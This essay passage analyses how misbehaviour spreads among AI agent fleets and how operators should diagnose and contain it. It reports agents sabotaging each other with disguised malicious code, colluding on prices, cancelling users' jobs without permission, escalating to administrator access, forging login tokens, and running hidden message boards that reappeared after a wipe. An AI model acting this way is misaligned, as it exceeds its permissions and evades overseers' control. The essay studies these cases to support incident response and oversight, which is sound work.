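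The 40 seeds in open groups led to 40 extra cases, or one per seed. This isn't quite the reproduction number, since some of the agents in those extra cases may have followed another persuaded agent instead of a seed, and a group of ten soon runs out of agents to persuade. Giving some groups one seed, others two and others four would show how quickly the effect levels off.

### Adding a common cause to the design

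Every group in this experiment has the same weights and instructions, so the four conditions can't show how much those affect behavior. To measure the effect of a common cause, the operator has to vary it too, for instance by giving half the groups in each condition impossible tasks. This would also show whether seeds are persuasive only when agents are already stuck.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that isolated a shared input in groups of nine agents, each of which could send a request to option A or option B. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts. In another, the researchers rearranged the same prompts so that each group saw nine different numbers. Across 24 groups, agents using the model Sol chose A almost equally often in the two conditions, 160 out of 216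 times with the same number and 158 with different numbers.

When every agent in a group saw the same number, all nine chose A in 17 groups, and at most two did in each of the other seven. None of these groups completed all eight possible jobs, which required at least six requests to A and two to B. Nine of the 24 groups whose agents saw different numbers did. The shared number made agents in a group act alike without changing how often agents chose A overall, which is how a common cause can imitate contagion.

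### Why 160 agents are worth about 52

Because agents in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, they again count for less than the same number of independent agents. With n agents in groups of m, and a correlation of ρ between any two agents in a group, Ogburn's formula for the equivalent number of independent agents becomes:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. With eight unseeded agents in each group and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 7 × 0.3, or 3.1. The 160 agents in each condition therefore provide only as much information as about 52 independent agents.

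If the operator wrongly treated the agents as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the seeds' effect would run from about 16 to 34 points. With the correction, it runs from about 10 to 40, which is still clear evidence of an effect. The channel itself has an estimated effect of 5 points, with an interval from about −5 to 15, so this experiment can't show whether an open channel without seeds does any harm. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many groups.

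Larger groups would help much less. If each group had 80 unseeded agents instead of eight, the total in each condition would rise from 160 to 1,600, but the effective number would rise only from 52 to 65. A group of any size counts as at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent agents. An experiment that compared 1,000 neighbors of seeded agents in one fleet with the agents in another fleet without seeds would have many agents but only one group in each condition.

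The correlation can also be useful evidence. Greenwood and Yule couldn't tell from clustering alone whether accidents were contagious, but this experiment randomly assigns which groups have an open channel. If cheating clusters much more in open groups than in closed ones, the channel is probably responsible.

### Anthropic's agents with conflicting orders

In Anthropic's experiment, three instances fought over one program in 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. The instances disguised malicious code as one another's and wrote self-copying programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some cases, agents apologized in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

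Sabotage required other instances to be present, but the study doesn't show whether one instance's sabotage provoked another's. All three shared the same weights and had incompatible orders, and each may have been disposed to attack anything that got in its way. Anthropic describes no control condition with a single instance, with compatible orders, or with a peaceful rival. The differences between models show that disposition matters, but models could differ in how readily they attack first or in how readily they retaliate.

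To distinguish retaliation from attacks an agent would make anyway, researchers could replace two of the instances with scripted rivals. In one condition the rivals would only overwrite the remaining agent's work, and in the other they would also lock its account. If the agent attacked in 70% of episodes in the first condition and 75% in the second, the lockouts would account for few of its attacks. If the figures were 10% and 75%, most of the attacks in the second condition would be retaliation for the lockouts.

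Anthropic used scripted peers in a separate experiment on trust. One agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, the agent's accuracy fell to about 62% with the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with Mythos 5. The agent can't influence a script or share dispositions with it, so the false reports must have caused the drop in accuracy. The experiment measures how easily another agent's false reports mislead a model, but it doesn't show whether the model would pass them on.

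Anthropic also tried removing a communication channel between agents. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. They began fixing prices almost immediately when they had a private channel, and they still colluded without one by matching prices to the penny on a public list. The list may have served as a second channel, but identical agents with identical costs might also have arrived at some of the same prices separately. A version with hidden prices could test this.

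### Two studies of teams

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

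Teams generally chose to save money at the expense of patients. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

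This is good evidence that working in a team changes what agents produce, but it doesn't show contagion. No team had a seeded agent, and each run produced one score for the whole team instead of a record of which agents behaved badly and when. A team could do worse than a single agent even if no agent influenced another, simply because the manager divided the job and nobody was responsible for the whole.

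Srinivasan and colleagues favor this kind of explanation, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, the catch rate was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points. However, the researchers didn't assign these behaviors at random, so something else could have affected both the behaviors and the score. Their experiment with a safety lead is stronger evidence. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the catch rate by 26 points. But the lead could change any file, so it may have fixed the program itself without changing how the other agents behaved.

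One arrangement added a group chat, which is similar to opening the channel without seeds. With the chat, the share of cases caught was an estimated 12.5 percentage points higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The teams without a chat still shared a workspace, so their channel wasn't fully closed.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) varied the channel more directly. Their agents served different users but had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared teams that could send messages with silent teams and with a single coordinator that served every user. They used 77 scenarios, normally with 20 runs of each arrangement.

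The effect of the message channel depended on the task, so an operator can't assume that an effect measured on one task will be the same on another. When Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, teams that could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 7% for silent teams and 64% for the coordinator. At the clinic, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of urgent patients, compared with 69.5% for teams that could send messages. The silent clinic teams could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

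In the budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model, while Opus 5 agents never did. If canceling one agent's job makes that agent more likely to cancel someone else's, the behavior is contagious. Paliskara and colleagues didn't seed any cancellations, so the counts can't show whether this happened.

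The researchers came closest to measuring spread with a harmless message. In scenarios where agents placed a group order, one user had a particular request, such as wanting only a side dish. The agent placing the order had usually been sent the request beforehand but often hadn't read it. The researchers reran orders that had gone wrong, and in some reruns they blocked the agent from ordering until it had read all its messages. With Opus 5, the order matched the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% without it. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Because the researchers controlled whether the agent read its messages first, the difference shows that exposure changed what it did. However, the block also delayed the order, so some of the improvement could come from the extra time. Following a reasonable request also doesn't show how readily an agent would follow a bad example.

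### Are seeded agents realistic?

An experiment with seeds measures the spread of whatever the seeds do, which may differ from what agents do on their own. Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write their unsafe histories, and Papadopoulos and colleagues selected texts because they spread well. Such seeds could be more or less persuasive than ordinary misbehaving agents. In the Hugging Face attack, agents posted working credentials and a method that others could use, while a seed that only recommends cheating gives them nothing to use. A clumsy seed might also make other agents suspect a test.

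The operator could instead let the misbehavior arise naturally and randomize only its trigger. For example, it could give two agents in some open groups impossible tasks and everyone else possible ones. Suppose this raises the rate of cheating among those two agents from 10% to 55%, an average of 0.9 extra cases per group. Suppose it also raises the rate among the other eight from 10% to 19%, an average of 0.72 extra cases. Each natural case would then lead to an average of 0.72/0.9, or 0.8, further cases. This calculation is valid only if the impossible tasks affect the other eight agents solely through the two agents' cheating. If the two agents also post complaints that the scoring is unfair, the complaints might lead others to cheat even when the two agents don't.

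The operator could instead collect seeds from ordinary runs. If 5% of isolated agents cheat on a certain kind of task, about 1,600 runs would supply the 80 seeds the design needs. The operator would save each agent's state just after it cheated and restart it inside a group. The unseeded groups would get honest agents with the same tasks. But if only one agent in ten thousand shows the misbehavior that worries the operator, collecting 80 seeds would take about 800,000 runs. The operator will then probably have to write the seeds, but can first compare written seeds with natural ones on a more common kind of cheating. If the written seeds persuade three times as many agents as the natural ones, the spread they produce for the rare behavior is probably too high as well.

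## How should the diagnosis change the response to an incident?

Replays and experiments take days to set up, but an operator whose agents are deleting backups may have only minutes. Operators therefore usually have to respond before they know the cause, even though the cause determines which responses will work.

In the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents, about five start misbehaving spontaneously, each case causes 1.8 more, and about 735 agents end up misbehaving. If the operator closes the notes file before any agent reads the bad advice, there will be about five cases. If the operator instead leaves the file open but rewrites the instructions so that spontaneous onset is half as common, the chance of avoiding a large outbreak rises from about 1% to about 10%, but a large outbreak still reaches about 734 agents.

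Now suppose that no agent reads another's notes, and a bad line in the instructions leads the same 735 agents to delete their backups. The operator has to remove that line. Closing the notes file or moving each agent to its own isolated machine wouldn't save any backups, because each agent would still have the line in its instructions.

| Measure | Effect on contagion | Effect on a common cause |
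|---|---|---|
| Close the channels between agents | Prevents new exposures | None |
| Isolate exposed agents | Keeps them from passing the behavior on | None; isolated agents go on failing |
| Clear shared notes and saved summaries | Removes text that could restart the spread | None, unless the text is the trigger |
| Remove the trigger, such as an impossible task | Prevents new starts but not spread already under way | Stops the failures |
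| Revert an update or withdraw the model | Helps if the replacement is less susceptible | Stops the failures if the replacement lacks the flaw |

Mixed cases usually need both kinds of measure. In the earlier example, the noon change leads three copies to delete their backups, and seven more do the same after reading those copies' notes. Reverting the change at 12:05, before any copy has acted, prevents all ten deletions. If the three have written their notes by 12:30, reverting the change then does not prevent the other seven deletions. Closing the notes file at 12:30 prevents those seven but leaves the bad instructions in place for any copies the operator starts later.

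Replacing a model doesn't remove what its agents left behind. On July 19, 2026, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found a signing key and code for forging login tokens, which agents involved in the earlier incident had left in the package server's cache. The new agents used them to make themselves administrators, according to OpenAI's technical report. Withdrawing the earlier model the day before would not have prevented this, but clearing the cache would at least have denied them the key.

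### The message board that came back

OpenAI had already cleared the agents' messages once. On July 4, heavy agent traffic made the package server unavailable, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline on July 5 and started a new one without the old messages early on July 6. They also removed a shared password from new agents' environments and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, agents were exchanging messages again, about 20 hours after the earliest run in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied.

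The messages disappeared as a side effect when OpenAI repaired a security flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance, so they were not trying to stop the agents from communicating. Agents could still create directories on the new server, which was all PHASEONE10841 needed to start the main board.

The board's return shows that new agents didn't need to read the old messages to start another board. In the earlier model, a wipe reduces current cases to zero but doesn't change the rates of spontaneous onset and adoption. If each agent has a one in ten thousand chance of starting a board, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 agents will start one, even after a wipe.

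Removing impossible tasks might have worked better. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. If the unsolved tasks also accounted for 93% of the chances to start a board, removing them would have cut the 95% to about 19%. The board from May began in a similar way, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking for it.

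But the return doesn't show that contagion was unimportant. Flu can come back to a town with another traveler and still spread from person to person once it arrives. The return also can't show which shared condition mattered most, since the weights, the kind of task and the possibility of a channel were all still present. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to vary them, for example by giving some agents only solvable tasks and others a server that hid each user's directories.

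The old board may also have influenced the new one through training. OpenAI trained the main model while agents were using the old board. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" model, apparently this one, to June 11. OpenAI's review of one of the training runs behind the model found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run. As with the wiki, training may have rewarded the habit and kept it in the weights after the messages were gone. The agents' switch from files to directory names fits this explanation, since training could pass on a general habit without the exact method. The switch is also consistent with agents in the same predicament coming up with the idea independently.

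In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will find new holes. This is a good argument for treating the common cause as well as closing the holes. Closing them is still useful because it can limit the damage while the developer works on the model, which may take months.

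Changing the instructions is much quicker than retraining. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its agents attacked systems outside their task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents had the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. OpenAI changed both together, so the test doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

From July 20, OpenAI took measures against both kinds of cause. It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, blocked the hacking test from running, and cut agents off from the package server. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work with the main model's family, and on July 25 it stopped training and running the model. This was a sensible response to a mixed case. But because OpenAI took these measures within a few days of one another, we can't tell from the end of the incident which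 were necessary.

### A decision before the cause is known

Suppose for now that either contagion or an update caused an incident at a company, but not both. Closing the notes file for a day would cost the company $20,000 in duplicated work, and reverting the update would cost $60,000. The company would lose $200,000 worth of data if it left the cause in place that day.

| Choice | Cost if contagion | Cost if the update |
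|---|---|---|
| Close the notes file | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Revert the update | $260,000 | $60,000 |
| Do both | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Do neither | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Let p be the probability of contagion. The expected cost of closing only the notes file is:

$20,000 + $200,000 × (1 − p)

This is less than the $80,000 cost of doing both if p is above 70%. The expected cost of only reverting the update is:

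$60,000 + $200,000 × p

The expected cost of only reverting the update is less than $80,000 if the probability of contagion is below 10%. So the company should close the notes file if contagion is more than 70% likely, revert the update if it is less than 10% likely, and do both in between. If the staff have time for only one measure, they should close the file if contagion is more than 40% likely and revert the update if it is less likely, because the two expected costs are equal at 40%.

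The thresholds are uneven because the measures have different costs. Closing the file costs little, so even a modest chance of contagion justifies it. In general, if closing costs c, reverting costs r, and the loss is L, the company should do both when the probability of contagion, p, is between c/L and 1 − r/L. That range exists only if c + r is less than L, and for a small incident, doing both may cost more than the damage.

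An incident can have both causes, so the company should skip the reversion only if the probability that the update played any part is below 30%. Suppose there is a 65% chance of contagion alone, a 15% chance of the update alone and a 20% chance of both. There is an 85% chance that contagion played a part and a 35% chance that the update did, so the company should take both measures.

A quick check of the access log may change these probabilities. If seven of the ten copies deleted their backups without opening the notes file, advice in that file can't have reached them directly. Unless the advice spread through another channel, the case for reverting the update becomes much stronger.

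Acting immediately can cost the company less than waiting for a better diagnosis. Suppose a replay test would identify the cause in two hours, contagion and the update are equally likely, and all the costs build up evenly over 24 hours. Waiting and then taking only the right measure would cost about $53,000 on average. Taking both measures immediately and lifting the unnecessary one after two hours would cost about $43,000. This assumes that the company can reverse the measures and that they don't destroy the evidence the test needs.

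### Public health and computer security

Epidemiologists make similar decisions during outbreaks. CDC's *Lesson 6* lists its steps in a conceptual order, with control measures after investigators confirm their hypotheses. In practice, health officials usually act as soon as they know the source and how the disease spreads, which may be early or late in the investigation. *Ten Steps of a Field Investigation* goes further and allows preliminary measures based on early information, before investigators have confirmed any hypothesis.

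Officials don't need a complete explanation to act. London's authorities disabled the Broad Street pump without knowing exactly what was in the water. An operator can likewise close a notes file without knowing why one of the notes is so persuasive. CDC's *Defining Field Epidemiology* describes how local, state and federal agencies began a huge investigation of Legionnaires' disease before anyone had identified the bacterium responsible. The aim of such investigations is to guide the choice of measures as quickly as possible.

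An operator of AI agents can pause all of them, which health officials cannot do with people. If the software can save each agent's state, the agents can continue from where they stopped. A false alarm then does much less harm than a mistaken quarantine, although a pause may still interrupt urgent work.

On June 27, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI has since made pausing its default response to serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

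NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, recommends that organizations have a policy stating who may disconnect or shut down their systems. Incident handlers should collect evidence and find root causes as well as limit the damage, and they should consider privacy, safety and AI risks along with security when making decisions. For AI agents, it would make sense to prepare separate plans for contagion and a common cause, plus a rule for starting both when the cause is unclear.

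NIST also notes that a service provider may detect an attack sooner than its customers because it can compare events across them. A company that supplies a model could do the same for misbehavior, whereas each customer would see only its own agents. If agents in fifty customers' fleets start deleting backups on the day of an update, and those fleets share no channel, a common cause is much more likely than contagion. NIST advises customers and providers to specify in their contracts who shares information and who may act on it, including who may immediately switch off a service.

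The available measures also depend on who controls the environment. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment: systems in which one organization governs every agent, environments that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments, such as the public internet, that have no central authority. An operator can close its own notes file in a minute, but it may have to ask the owner of a public wiki to close it. Even then, the operator can stop its own agents or change their instructions. An operator that rents its model can't fix a flaw in the weights, but it can switch to another model.

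### What to save before containment

Containment can destroy the evidence needed to tell whether it was the right response. Killing an agent may erase its working memory and temporary files, including text it read but never copied into its log. Pausing it first lets the operator save its full context, files and running programs. These are the most urgent to save because some of them exist only while the agent is running.

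Next, the operator should save every version of each shared note, along with who wrote it, who opened it and in what order. The final version isn't enough, because an agent may have acted on a line that somebody later deleted. The operator should also save instructions, web pages and tool results exactly as each agent received them. Without a record of where each item came from, an investigator may be unable to tell an engineer's note from another agent's.

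The operator must also save these records somewhere the agents can't change them. OpenAI copied the July message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out. An operator that copies its logs continuously to a separate system can avoid this doubt.

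Reverting an update can erase the old instructions or make it unclear which agents had which version. Before changing anything, the operator should record the model version, the temperature and other settings, any random seeds, and the full instructions. If the operator rents the model, it should ask the provider to keep that exact version available. A withdrawn model shouldn't be deleted, since investigators may need it for replays.

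Records of agents that behaved well are the easiest to overlook, and routine cleanup may delete them within days. But investigators need them to compare with the records of agents that misbehaved, a comparison the July investigation lacked. An operator with 30,000 agents doesn't need to keep everything, and could save the records of every agent that misbehaved and of a random sample of 1,000 others. It could also save a list of which agents used each channel, so that it can look for unexposed agents with similar tasks.

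Even when records are saved, investigators may not get to use them. OpenAI preserved the old package server's storage, so the messages from before July 6 may still exist. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from that period and didn't compare the old board with the new one.

The way an operator lifts its measures can also provide evidence. Suppose the company has closed the notes files of 40 groups of agents and reverted an update in all of them. It could reopen the files in 20 randomly chosen groups, with the old notes still in them and only dummy backups on the machines. If deletions then rose only in those groups, that would suggest that the notes were causing them. Restoring everything at once would be a little faster, but the company would learn almost nothing from it.

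### METR's proposal for investigations

A bad action doesn't reveal its cause, so *model forensics*, the investigation of a model's reasons for acting, may have to follow containment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behavior, they have mostly found benign explanations. If the cause was a confusing instruction, rewriting it may be enough, but if it was a goal the model learned in training, the developer may have to withdraw the model.

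In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would ask what the agents did and why, whether instances colluded, which training reinforced the behavior, and whether the company's remedies would address the causes of the behavior. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

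METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behavior changes. This could test whether the old message board led to the new one. Researchers could train a version of the model without the runs in which agents used the old board, give that version and the original the July tasks on a clean server, and count how often each starts a new board. A large difference would show that wiping the server had left an important part of the cause in the weights.

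Such a test could be very expensive, because it might mean repeating much of the model's training. Even without retraining, the six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Researchers might try the test on a smaller model first, although a small model might never start a message board.

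Complete transcripts also raise privacy problems, because they can contain customers' documents, passwords and private messages. The Hugging Face attack didn't affect OpenAI's customer data, but the agents downloaded private data and credentials from Hugging Face, so some transcripts may contain other people's secrets. Investigators could work on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI, and use software to hide personal details. But heavy redaction could remove the phrase that shows one agent copying another, so someone needs to keep a protected original.

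A company may also have commercial reasons to limit access. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and it could redact anything that wasn't public. They reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, later asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators.

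Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Such a body wouldn't need a company's consent, but it could examine only what the company had kept. If an operator had already wiped the agents' memories and deleted the records of those that behaved well, investigators could no longer compare them with the agents that misbehaved.
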